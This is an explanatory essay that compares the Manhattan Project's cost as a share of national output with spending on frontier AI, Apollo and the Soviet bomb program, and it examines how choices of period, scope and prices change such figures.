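# The Cost of the Manhattan Project and of Frontier AI as Shares of National Output

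## What a program's share of national output measures

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, ran from 1942 to 1946. In its most expensive year, it took about 0.4 percent of the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Writers on artificial intelligence now compare the cost of AI data centers with that figure, most often using Stargate, the $500 billion venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025. The comparison raises the question of whether only states will be able to build a frontier AI cluster if one costs as large a share of the economy as the first atomic bombs did. A frontier AI cluster is a set of linked chips, with its building and power supply, large enough to train one of the most capable models of its day.

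### The fraction and the choices behind it

A cost share is spending divided by output:

cost share = spending on the program in a period ÷ GDP in the same period

Program spending and national output are both measured in the prices of the time, so their ratio needs no adjustment for inflation. Whoever computes it has to decide what counts as the program, which period to cover and whose output to divide by. Each decision can change the result severalfold.

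A program's share of GDP depends on the period measured. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) compared the Manhattan Project with the moon landings in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Both programs had a peak-year share of 0.4 percent, meaning that each cost 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year. But Apollo lasted fourteen fiscal years to the Manhattan Project's five, and it cost more than four times as much in 2008 dollars ($98 billion against $22 billion). A cumulative share reflects this difference because it divides a program's whole cost by one stated year's GDP. Apollo cost $3.0 billion in 1966, its peak year, and $19.4 billion in total, so its cumulative share of 1966 GDP is about six and a half times its peak-year share, or roughly 2.6 percent.

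The cumulative share can also mislead, because it divides many years' spending by one year's output. A long enough program will look large by this measure even if it never took much of national output in any single year. Federal energy research from 1974 to 2008 cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars by the CRS's count, more than Apollo, but it took only 0.1 percent of GDP in its peak year.

Averages cause similar trouble. Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* reports a projection by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that US investment in AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Anyone who sets that beside the bomb's 0.4 percent is comparing an eight-year average, most of it still a forecast, with one peak year that is long past. (If anything the mismatch makes AI look smaller than it should, since an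 average can't exceed its own peak.)

Deciding which spending belongs to the program is harder. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the Apollo-era peak at around 0.8 percent of GDP, twice the CRS figure. It counts all of NASA and not only the moon program, but that explains only part of the difference. CRS lists $4.5 billion for NASA in 1966 and $3.0 billion for Apollo, so counting all of NASA would raise the CRS figure from 0.4 percent to 0.6 percent.

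AI has no budget line, so estimates of its share depend more on what they include. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts AI-related data center construction, hardware and networking at about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, and computing infrastructure of every kind at about 1.5 percent. The economics newsletter Apricitas added software to data centers and computers and got roughly 3.5 percent, though only part of that software is related to AI. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection also includes power systems, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). Even the narrowest count, 0.8 percent, depends on a judgment, because Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending to the present and attributes any spending above it to AI.

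CRS also calculated peak-year spending as a share of federal outlays. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4 percent of GDP, but the Manhattan Project took 1 percent of federal outlays and Apollo took 2.2 percent. The Manhattan Project's share of outlays was smaller because the federal government spent about two fifths of national output during the war and less than a fifth in the 1960s.

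The size of the economy matters more in comparisons between countries. Forbes Croatia's *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm TS Lombard that put AI investment this year at about 2 percent of GDP in the United States, 0.7 percent in Norway and Saudi Arabia, and 0.4 percent in China. China still buys far more computing with its 0.4 percent than Norway does with its 0.7 percent, because the Chinese economy is so much bigger. Ranking countries by share compares the burden on their economies, and can produce the opposite order from ranking them by capacity.

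The spending and the GDP it is divided by should also cover the same territory. American companies build a good deal abroad. To estimate US spending on data center switches, Epoch AI counts only 70 percent of worldwide sales, which is roughly the US share of the big cloud companies' capital spending. Dividing those companies' worldwide spending by US GDP overstates the burden on the US economy.

### Bringing an old price up to date

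CRS puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, spread over five fiscal years. Berg and Ho put 0.4 percent of today's US GDP at about $122 billion, which is more than five times as much but represents a single year of spending. The CRS total averages about $4 billion a year in 2008 dollars, so the gap between the annual amounts is closer to thirtyfold.

Some of that gap comes from prices, which have risen by about half since 2008, and some from setting a peak year against an average one. Most of it comes from growth. An inflation adjustment gives the price today of the goods that the money would have bought then. Share-equivalent dollars are the sum that would be the same part of today's GDP as the program was of GDP then:

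share-equivalent dollars = cost then × (GDP today ÷ GDP then)

GDP is the price level times real output, so the same thing can be written another way:

share-equivalent dollars = inflation-adjusted cost × (real output today ÷ real output then)

The second line holds exactly when the adjustment uses the GDP deflator, the price index for all of an economy's output. It also shows why the gap between the two sums widens as an economy grows.

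In *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, the economic historians Officer and Williamson use the example of the Empire State Building, which cost $41 million in 1931. Adjusted for inflation with the GDP deflator, that is $507 million in 2011 dollars. The same share of US output in 2011 would be about $8.1 billion, which is sixteen times as much because real output grew by that factor over those eighty years.

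The investor Tunguz draws the same contrast for the Second World War. US defense spending in 1944 comes to $1,152 billion in 2025 dollars, but the same share of today's $30.5 trillion economy would be $11.5 trillion. He takes 1944 GDP to be $175 billion, which looks low. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which keeps the US national accounts, now estimates it at about $224 billion, which would reduce his $11.5 trillion figure to about $8.6 trillion. A large gap between the two methods remains after the correction, but any error in an old GDP estimate directly affects the share-equivalent.

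An inflation-adjusted figure is better for estimating what it would cost to replicate the wartime uranium plants, but the share of national output is the right measure of whether AI now burdens the economy as the bomb did. MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* recommends the share for projects because past economies had less labor and material for all their projects together, so a given amount of either was a larger sacrifice. Williamson and Cain, in *Defining Measures of Worth*, argue that a price index becomes a worse guide the further apart the two dates are, and find that the choice of measure can change a comparison between 1800 and today by a factor of up to 2,000.

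The $122 billion figure is only approximate because it is based on a rounded share of GDP. Anything from 0.35 to 0.45 percent rounds to 0.4 percent, which on a GDP of $30.5 trillion is about $107 billion to $137 billion.

### Forty-four Manhattan Projects

TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with about $36 billion for the Manhattan Project, making the AI total about 44 times as large.

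The $36 billion is adjusted for inflation but not for the growth of the economy since 1945. Al Jazeera's *Visualising AI spending* explains that the $1.6 trillion is corporate investment worldwide from 2013 to 2024. The comparison therefore sets twelve years of spending by companies everywhere against five years of spending by one government. The $1.6 trillion comes from Stanford University's AI Index, and Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counts mergers and acquisitions as corporate investment, so some of the money went to buying existing companies rather than building anything.

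The comparison looks quite different when spending is measured as a share of output in a single year. The index puts corporate AI investment at $252.3 billion in 2024, a little over 0.2 percent of that year's world output of about $110 trillion. That is roughly half the share of US output that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The low percentage doesn't mean AI spending is small, because the denominator is the whole world's output and spending has climbed steeply since 2024. TechRadar itself cites an estimate from the investment firm Bridgewater Associates of around $650 billion in 2026 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone. Still, the "forty-four" figure reflects the choice of units more than anything about AI.

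The historical totals are also uncertain. Al Jazeera puts Apollo's cost at $250 billion in 2024 dollars, while CRS put it at $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices rose by less than half between those years, so most of the difference must come from the choice of price index or from what each estimate counts as part of Apollo.

### Burden, difficulty and scarcity

A program's share of national output measures its burden, the part of a year's production that went to the program and so could not go to another purpose. MeasuringWorth's *Glossary of Terms* calls this a project's "economy cost" and treats it as a measure of the project's importance to society as a whole, though people often infer more from it than that.

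A program's share of national output is poor evidence of its technical difficulty. The Manhattan Project and the moon landing program had the same peak-year share, but that doesn't mean they were equally hard. Federal energy research cost more than five times as much as the bomb in 2008 dollars, yet CRS notes that observers have generally thought it less successful. CRS attributes this mainly to differences in goals and customers rather than budget size. The bomb builders had one clear goal and a government customer, while energy researchers had several conflicting goals and had to satisfy a market. The share also doesn't measure military value, since the Manhattan Project's would still have been 0.4 percent if the bombs had failed to go off.

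Money may not have been the scarce input. The original estimate for the bomb was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project ended up costing about fifteen times that. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what CRS describes as essentially a "blank check", though they knew almost nothing about the work. The project also needed priority access to materials, which it got through a wartime priority rating, AAA. Berg and Ho compare this rating with the government's present powers under the Defense Production Act.

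AI builders also have to wait for workers and resources. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reports that the US construction industry is short almost 350,000 workers this year, and that analysts see too few specialists for cooling and electrical jobs. Morten Wierod, who runs the electrical equipment maker ABB, told Reuters that there are not enough people and resources to build everything companies have planned, according to TechRadar.

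Shortages also distort spending totals by pushing up prices. Amazon paid $700 million for 188 acres in Northern Virginia that, according to Axios, a homebuilder had assembled for $51 million. The difference adds nearly $650 million to Amazon's data center spending without adding any computing capacity.

### A training run, a cluster and a buildout

"The cost of frontier AI" can mean the cost of at least three things, which differ greatly in size: a training run, a cluster or a buildout. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it usually lasts weeks or months. A cluster is the equipment used for the run, and it is later used for other work. A buildout is all of a company's or country's investment in AI data centers over some period, both for training models and for serving users. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes the data centers, power, cooling,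 networks and chips that companies need for "training and deploying" models.

Suppose a cluster costs $122 billion, the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year. Berg and Ho assume a training run of 100 days and write chips off over four years. If the whole cluster depreciates on that schedule, one run uses up about 7 percent of its life, or about $8 billion before energy and staff, which is 0.03 percent of US GDP. The developer's spending is therefore 0.4 percent of GDP if it has to buy the cluster, but closer to 0.03 percent, plus the owner's profit, if it can rent the cluster for the run.

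The Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent of national output covers the laboratory at Los Alamos, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the plutonium works at Hanford. The government paid for the uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb at the same time because it did not know which would work. The figure is therefore comparable to the cost of a computing cluster or one company's buildout, not to the cost of a training run.

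### Two senses of "state-scale"

People who call frontier AI "state-scale" may mean that it costs as much as a large state program or that a state has to run it. Berg and Ho separate these meanings. They describe an "AI Manhattan Project" as one that the US government initiates, that receives investment at a fraction of GDP similar to the original's, and that pools private computing resources. A project could have any of these features without the others.

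Private industry passed the Manhattan Project's share long before the AI boom. The telecommunications buildout around 2000, paid for by telephone and cable companies, peaked at roughly 1 to 2 percent of US GDP, according to figures in Forbes Croatia. That spending was spread across many firms, while the Manhattan Project was one organization with one budget, so a single company is a fairer comparison. Bridgewater's figure of $650 billion for four companies averages more than $160 billion each, or about 0.5 percent of US GDP. Part of that money goes abroad, and each company spreads it over many sites. The companies also lack the government's power to give a project an AAA priority rating for materials. Even so, they are state-scale actors in size, meaning public or private bodies that can spend on one program what only large national programs once spent.

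## Accounting records of the Manhattan Project

The 0.4 percent figure comes from Deborah Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service. She took the project's costs from its official history, and her GDP and federal spending figures from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The official history is *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the first volume of a history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb plants from the Army at the start of 1947. Hewlett, the AEC's chief historian, had access to classified files, but by his own account AEC officials could change what he wrote. That matters less for a table of monthly spending than for an account of who decided what.

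### The share year by year

An appendix to the official history lists monthly spending from August 1942 to December 1946 by the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organization that ran the project. Stan Norris, a biographer of General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, copied the list into a comment on *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), a post by a historian of nuclear secrecy. In his copy, the monthly figures add up to the annual totals, and the annual totals add up to $2,191 million, which matches the $2.2 billion in Stine's report. The table below shows each year's spending as a share of that year's GDP, as estimated by the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

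| Year | Spending ($ million) | GDP ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 (from August) | 16 | 166 | 0.01% |
| 1943 | 345 | 203 | 0.17% |
| 1944 | 939 | 224 | 0.42% |
| 1945 | 610 | 228 | 0.27% |
| 1946 | 281 | 228 | 0.12% |
| Whole project | 2,191 | 224 (1944) | 0.98% |

The project's most expensive year was 1944, when it cost 0.42 percent of GDP. Using the unrounded share raises the share-equivalent sum from $122 billion to about $128 billion. The project's total cost was just under 1 percent of 1944 GDP.

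Peak annual spending rounds to 0.4 percent of GDP whether it is measured by calendar year, by fiscal year or over any twelve consecutive months. The most expensive twelve months, April 1944 to March 1945, cost $946 million, less than 1 percent more than calendar 1944. The federal fiscal year then ran from July to June, and the most expensive one, fiscal 1945, cost $857 million, or 0.38 percent of GDP. Monthly spending reached $111 million in August 1944, a rate that would have come to 0.6 percent of GDP over a full year.

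### The wrong year in the CRS table

Stine puts the project's spending in its peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP, and a note under the table gives that year as 1946. But the project spent $281 million in 1946, or 0.12 percent of GDP, so either the year or the percentage must be wrong.

The table contains enough information to tell which is wrong. If the same sum was 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal outlays (everything the federal government spent), outlays must have been about 40 percent of GDP. Because both percentages are rounded, the ratio could be from 33 to 47 percent. Comparing OMB's historical tables with the project's monthly spending shows which years fit this range.

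| Fiscal year (July–June) | Project spending ($ million) | Federal outlays ($ billion) | Project's share of outlays | Outlays as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 77 | 78.6 | 0.10% | about 43% |
| 1944 | 730 | 91.3 | 0.80% | about 43% |
| 1945 | 857 | 92.7 | 0.92% | about 41% |
| 1946 | 356 | 55.2 | 0.64% | about 24% |

Federal outlays fell to about 24 percent of GDP in fiscal 1946, which began about six weeks before Japan surrendered. That is well outside the range, so the two percentages are for a war year. Stine also writes that funding rose rapidly and then fell rapidly in all three programs she compares, which could hardly be true of the Manhattan Project if its funding had peaked in its final year.

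The most likely explanation is that 1946 is a typo for 1944. Dividing the $939 million spent in calendar 1944 by outlays for fiscal 1944 gives 1.03 percent, which matches Stine's 1.0. That calculation mixes calendar and fiscal years, and using fiscal years for both gives a peak of 0.92 percent. The figure of 0.4 percent of GDP holds either way, but using 1946 would give a share of GDP less than a third as large.

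### Where the money went

Hewlett and Anderson's appendix also breaks down spending by site through the end of 1945. The Brookings Institution reprinted those totals in its study of the cost of US nuclear weapons. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) added the official history's split between plant and operations. Sums in the next table are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

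| Site or purpose | Plant | Operations | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all | 883 | 306 | 1,188 | 63% |
| – K-25, gaseous diffusion | 458 | 54 | 512 | 27% |
| – Y-12, electromagnetic separation | 301 | 177 | 478 | 25% |
| – Other Oak Ridge | 124 | 75 | 199 | 11% |
| Hanford | 340 | 50 | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 21 | 83 | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 37 | 37 | 74 | 4% |
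| Research and development | 63 | 6 | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 23 | 15 | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 16 | 11 | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,382 | 508 | 1,890 | 100% |

The monthly list totals $1,910 million by the same date, about 1 percent more. Some of the difference may be $15 million that the District transferred in August 1942 to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that had run the early research.

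Los Alamos received 4 percent of the money, while the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford received 84 percent. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb project was arguably more industrial production than scientific research, and notes that Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, saw it much the same way.

About 73 percent of the total counts as "plant", a term Hewlett and Anderson don't define. Wellerstein guesses that it covers construction and other one-time purchases, while "operations" covers daily costs such as labor and electricity. If he is right, plant is the closest ledger category to the capital expenditure that AI companies report. Applying the 73 percent to 1944 would give plant spending of about 0.31 percent of GDP that year. This is probably too low, because construction employment peaked in 1944. A proper calculation would require the costs of each facility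 in each year, which Brookings notes are apparently unknown.

The large share for plant also inflates the average cost per bomb. Brookings divides about $20 billion (in 1996 dollars, up to August 1945) by the four devices the project had built and gets $5 billion each. This charges the full cost of the factories to their first few products, as if an AI developer charged the full cost of a computing cluster to the first model trained on it. The plants were built to keep making material, so a fifth bomb would have cost far less than that average.

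### The price of trying several methods at once

A fission bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically the same as the rest, so it can only be separated by its slightly lower mass. K-25 did this by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter atoms cross a little faster. Y-12 used magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, since the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. Hanford avoided the problem by using reactors to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists could extract because it is a different element.

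In 1942 nobody had run any of these processes on an industrial scale. That December Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, but that no schedule could guarantee beating Germany. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and plutonium, a smaller "compromise" electromagnetic plant, and heavy water production, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves recalled in his memoir, excerpted by the blog Isegoria (2025), that practical reasons had narrowed several possible ways of separating uranium to two. The builders later added a third method, thermal diffusion, at the S-50 plant, which cost $16 million.

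Testing the methods one after another would have been cheaper but slower, and Roosevelt's advisers feared that Germany would use the time. The project followed the same reasoning on a smaller scale when it spent $27 million on heavy water plants as a backup in case graphite failed to slow neutrons properly in the Hanford reactors. The graphite worked, and the project made no large-scale use of the heavy water during the war.

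K-25, Y-12 and Hanford together cost $1,380 million, or 73 percent of the total to the end of 1945. The ledger suggests that building only one, without the others as insurance, would have saved between $868 million and $990 million, depending on the plant, or about half of the total. If the project's leaders had known in advance which plant to build, spending might have peaked nearer 0.2 percent of GDP than 0.4 percent.

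That estimate probably overstates the saving. A single plant would have had to be larger to match the output of three, and by 1945 K-25 was supplying partly enriched uranium to Y-12, so the two had become stages of one process. Still, a good part of the 0.4 percent was spent because the project was rushed and did not know which methods would work. A later program that already knew could have avoided the spending caused by that uncertainty.

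### From $148 million to $2.2 billion

The fifteenfold overrun on the original $148 million estimate comes from comparing different periods. The estimate covered only 1942 to 1944, and the District had spent $1,300 million by the end of 1944, so the overrun for the same years was about ninefold. Stine doesn't explain which plants the $148 million was supposed to pay for, and some of the increase must have come from a bigger project rather than from bad costing. Plans for the town at Oak Ridge, for instance, grew from about 13,000 residents to between 40,000 and 45,000 by the summer of 1943, according to Atomic Archive.

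Spread evenly over three years, $148 million would have been 0.02 to 0.03 percent of GDP a year, too little for the project to have become a benchmark for national effort.

The $2.2 billion is also a slightly misleading figure for the cost of building the first atomic bombs. Atomic Archive dates that total to the end of the war, but the monthly list shows only $1,755 million spent by the end of August 1945. The remaining fifth paid for running and expanding the complex until the AEC took over.

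Congress never openly debated this spending, because very few of its members knew what the project was. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) explains that the money came from appropriations to the Army Corps of Engineers and from an account he supervised called "Expediting Production". When the War Department needed more, he and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, mentioned the project in general terms to House appropriators in closed sessions.

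In February 1945 the "Expediting Production" account ran short, and Patterson asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into it. He told the members the president had ordered the work, it was most important to winning the war, and it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection. His figure was a little low or out of date, since the District's spending had passed $1.2 billion in November 1944 and reached $1.368 billion by the end of January.

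Some members were less patient. A project with 120,000 workers was impossible to hide from their constituents, who passed on rumors of waste and expensive housing. The Truman Committee, a Senate panel that investigated war spending, decided to visit the Hanford site, but the War Department refused. Congressman Engel, who sat on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, had wanted to visit the project a year earlier and was now threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson met Engel and told him that he did not know the nature of the project himself and relied on the reputations of Bush and the industrial contractors. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of costs for land, housing and roads, which a congressman could judge without learning what the plants made. He also proposed letting two senators and two representatives tour the main sites.

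The bomb's cost is hard to check today because the published budgets of the time had no line for it, and both accounts that Patterson drew on also paid for other things. The 0.4 percent figure therefore depends on the District's own books, as the AEC's historians printed them.

### What the ledger leaves out

The ledger omits the cost of the aircraft. Between 1943 and 1945, the Army Air Forces' Project SILVERPLATE modified 46 B-29 bombers to carry atomic bombs, trained their crews, and supported them on the Pacific island of Tinian, from which they flew to Japan. Brookings leaves out the project's cost of $76 million in 1996 dollars, which is less than $7 million at wartime prices by Brookings' own conversion. That figure probably excludes the price of the bombers, which a comment under Wellerstein's post puts at roughly $640,000 each, or about $29 million for 46. Adding both amounts would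 increase the ledger's total by about 2 percent and leave the peak-year share at 0.4 percent.

The whole B-29 program cost about $3 billion, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Counting all of it as part of the atomic bomb would more than double the bomb's cost, but that would be hard to defend, since the Air Forces bought nearly 4,000 of the planes and used almost all of them for ordinary bombing. The atomic bomb wasn't the most expensive weapon of the war. The B-29 program cost more, and American spending on tanks from 1942 to 1945 came to $64 billion in 1996 dollars by Brookings' figures, about three times as much as the bomb.

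The ledger also omits what the project borrowed. Groves wrote that defense projects needed far more copper than the country could supply, so the Treasury lent silver to wind the magnets at Y-12. The project later returned the silver, so the loan wouldn't appear as a purchase, even though it tied up a large national stock for several years.

### Shares of workers and electricity

Shares of real resources, such as labor, can be used to check the money figures because they don't depend on prices or GDP estimates. According to a once-secret personnel report that Wellerstein found, the project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Other counts are close, including Patterson's 120,000 in early 1945 and the rounded 130,000 that Wellerstein uses elsewhere. The US labor force was between 53 and 56 million, so the project employed a little over 0.2 percent of it at its peak.

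This is about half the project's share of GDP in the same year. The gap makes sense because the project's budget also paid for pumps, steel, graphite and magnets, which were made by suppliers' employees. If suppliers employed roughly as many people on the project's orders as the sites did, the two shares would match. The Veterans Breakfast Club thinks suppliers probably employed more people on this work than the project employed directly.

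Counting every hire over the life of the project gives a much higher figure. Wellerstein reads about 610,000 hires off a graph in the personnel report, and estimates that around 485,000 of them came before the end of August 1945, or about 0.9 percent of the labor force. Turnover explains the difference. Construction crews at Hanford lost an average of 20 percent of their workers every month, and those at Oak Ridge lost 17 percent. Because the totals count hires, anyone who quit and came back is counted twice.

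The project took a far larger share of the Army's own building program. The Veterans Breakfast Club cites an estimate that the project was using more than half of all Army construction labor and steel in 1943.

In August 1945, Oak Ridge used about 0.9 percent of the electricity generated in the United States, about one-sixteenth of the share popularly claimed. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the District under Groves, wrote in 1987 that Oak Ridge consumed one-seventh of the country's electric power at full operation. Atomic Archive repeats this, as does a sign near the site, reproduced in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*. The physicist Cameron Reed compared the claim with the records in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. All of Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours that August, its highest sustained consumption of the war, while the country was generating about 272.8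 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 22.7 billion a month.

Reed suspects that Nichols used the wrong denominator. Oak Ridge drew its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility with a capacity of 2,507 megawatts at the end of the war. Oak Ridge could take up to 310 megawatts, about one-eighth of that. One-seventh of the country's generation would have been an average of about 4,400 megawatts, far more than the TVA could produce.

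Even the 0.9 percent figure is for the busiest month at one site. Y-12, which used most of Oak Ridge's electricity, consumed about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours from November 1943 to July 1945, roughly a third of 1 percent of national generation in that period. None of these figures includes Hanford.

### Apollo and the rest of NASA

The Manhattan District existed to build the bomb, so its total spending was nearly the same as the program's. Apollo was one program within NASA, and its share of GDP depends heavily on which NASA costs are included.

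In Stine's figures, Apollo spending was 0.4 percent of GDP and all NASA spending was about 0.6 percent, both below Epoch AI's 0.8 percent. But her $4.5 billion for NASA appears to cover only the agency's research and development account, leaving out construction and administration. OMB's historical tables list NASA's total outlays in fiscal 1966 as $5.9 billion, or a little under 0.8 percent of GDP, which accounts for most of the gap between her NASA figure and Epoch AI's.

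Both shares are correct, but they suit different comparisons. One large AI cluster is more like Apollo, while a technology company's yearly capital expenditure, which covers many sites and purposes, is more like NASA's whole budget. Comparing all of that expenditure with Apollo's 0.4 percent makes it look about twice as large as comparing it with NASA's share.

Even for Apollo, it is uncertain which costs count as part of the program. Stine uses a total of $19.4 billion, which includes the program's first studies but excludes the Skylab space station and the 1975 joint flight with the Soviet Union. NASA has also published a total of $25.4 billion, almost a third higher, without explaining how it calculated it.

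## Reconstructed estimates of the Soviet bomb program

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. Historians have no monthly record of spending on the program like the one the Manhattan District kept. Artemov (2020), in *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта*, a study of how the project got its resources, writes that only very general data on its cost exist. Estimates of the program's share of Soviet output therefore have to be pieced together from investment percentages, plan targets and price indexes. They range from 0.4 to 0.9 percent a year up to the first test, and this range depends on several assumptions.

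### Why there is no Soviet ledger

The project was exempt from most of the financial controls that leave records. Artemov (2019) describes the arrangements in *Мобилизация и конкуренция в советском атомном проекте*. Builders could start on atomic sites without approved designs or cost estimates. The state budget paid for construction and running costs under the heading "Special expenditures", which had no fixed limit, and the Finance Ministry was only told how much to set aside. Factories working for the project could also borrow from the State Bank through a special credit line. The budget later repaid these loans, so adding them to the budget payments would count some of the work twice.

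Drawing on the opened Soviet archives, Harrison (2001), in *Providing for Defense*, found that officials usually kept truthful totals and withheld sensitive figures rather than falsifying them. But so many civilian factories did military work that, in his view, even Soviet leaders would have struggled to know how much they were spending on defense. The cost of the bomb program is hard to establish for a similar reason, since many of its suppliers belonged to other ministries and invested under those ministries' plans.

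Even a complete set of accounts would be hard to interpret, because officials set the prices. Consumer goods carried a heavy turnover tax that machinery and construction mostly escaped, so investment looks like a smaller share of national output than it was. The government also changed the price system twice during the project. In December 1947 it ended rationing and exchanged cash at ten old roubles for one new one, but left wages unchanged. In January 1949 it raised wholesale prices in heavy industry to reduce subsidies, then began cutting them the next year. Fomin (2023), in *Послевоенная экономика СССР*, cites an estimate by the economist Khanin that wholesale prices of investment goods rose by an average of 5.3 percent a year from 1940 to 1950. That comes to about 68 percent over the decade.

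The estimated share can also depend heavily on the measure of national income. Soviet statisticians used net material product, which leaves out most services and so gives a smaller denominator than GDP. Western economists rebuilt the Soviet accounts as gross national product (GNP), which is close to GDP for an economy with little foreign income. In Harrison's wartime figures, defense took more than 60 percent of GNP in 1942 and 1943 at prewar prices, but a much smaller share of net material product at the prices of the time, because food prices had soared while weapons had become cheaper to make.

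Forced labor also distorts the cost figures. According to Artemov, convicts, prisoners of war and deportees at first made up more than half of the project's builders. They earned extra food and shorter sentences for meeting quotas. Any amount the accounts charged for their work was a poor measure of what the economy gave up by using them there.

### The rouble figures

Artemov reports that the project took 3 percent of all Soviet capital investment during the 1946–1950 five-year plan and 4 percent during the next one, not counting what supplier ministries invested on its behalf. He gives no rouble total for 1945 to 1949.

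The figures for the expansion after the first test are more direct. In October 1949 the government approved a separate plan for the atomic industry to produce 153 bombs by the end of 1954, with 20 billion roubles for investment. A year later the government raised this to 27 billion, and actual spending exceeded that. The planners never calculated the industry's running costs.

The percentages and the plan are at least consistent with each other. The plan's 27 billion roubles come to 5.4 billion a year. By Fomin's figures, 4 percent of all Soviet investment in 1951 was about 3.0 billion roubles in 1937 prices. The two amounts match if investment prices had risen by about 80 percent since 1937. That is plausible, since Khanin estimates that they rose by 68 percent between 1940 and 1950 alone.

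Fomin uses the economist Abram Bergson's estimate that Soviet GNP in 1940 was 435 billion roubles in that year's prices. He also uses estimates by Moorsteen and Powell that output returned to its 1940 level in 1947 and was 21.5 percent above it by 1950. In 1940 prices, GNP was thus about 435 billion roubles in 1947 and 529 billion in 1950. Assuming steady growth between those years, it was about 465 billion in 1948. The next table shows the project's annual investment as a share of GNP, with all amounts in billions of roubles.

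| Basis of the estimate | Years | Investment per year | GNP | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of all investment, in 1937 prices | 1946–50 | 1.4 | 465 | 0.31% |
| 3% of all investment, in 1955 prices | 1946–50 | 2.7 | 465 | 0.57% |
| 20 billion plan, GNP in 1940 prices | 1950–54 | 4.0 | 529 | 0.76% |
| 20 billion plan, GNP raised by 68% | 1950–54 | 4.0 | 886 | 0.45% |
| 27 billion plan, GNP in 1940 prices | 1950–54 | 5.4 | 529 | 1.02% |
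| 27 billion plan, GNP raised by 68% | 1950–54 | 5.4 | 886 | 0.61% |

For 1946–1950, the first estimate is probably too low because it compares investment in 1937 prices with output in the higher prices of 1940. The second is probably too high because it values investment at higher prices than output. It starts from the official Soviet investment total of about 443 billion roubles over the five years, which Fomin believes is in 1955 prices. Both estimates use the same figure for the project's share of all investment, so the choice of prices alone makes the second nearly twice the first.

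Comparing the 1950–1954 plan with GNP in 1940 prices overstates its share of output, because the plan's roubles bought less than prewar ones. Raising GNP by 68 percent corrects for this only if all prices rose as fast as those of investment goods. The estimates also leave out growth after 1950, which would lower the share, and spending beyond the 27 billion roubles, which would raise it.

These shares cover investment only. About 73 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending went to plant. The Soviet split between plant and other spending is unknown, but if it was similar, total Soviet spending was about 0.4 to 0.8 percent of GNP a year in 1946–1950 and 0.6 to 1.4 percent in 1950–1954.

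### A check in dollars and a check in workers

Artemov also cites rough estimates that the first bombs cost about the same in both countries. The Manhattan Project had spent $1,755 million by the end of August 1945. At the official exchange rate of 5.3 roubles to the dollar, that is 9.3 billion roubles, but Fomin considers this rate clearly too low. Harrison writes that during the war, the official rate made weapons from the United States look too cheap beside Soviet ones, so the authorities added a tariff before charging the army for them.

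Fomin quotes two better exchange rates for 1944 from Harrison's earlier work, based on what each currency could buy. A dollar was worth 5.40 roubles for machinery and 8.96 roubles for vehicles and the main industrial goods. At these rates, the American bomb cost 9.5 billion and 15.7 billion roubles respectively. Spread over the four years up to the Soviet test, the cost is 0.5 to 0.9 percent of 1947 Soviet GNP a year across the three conversions.

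This range overlaps the one from investment data but only weakly confirms it. Whoever first judged the two programs equally expensive must have used an exchange rate, which Artemov doesn't give.

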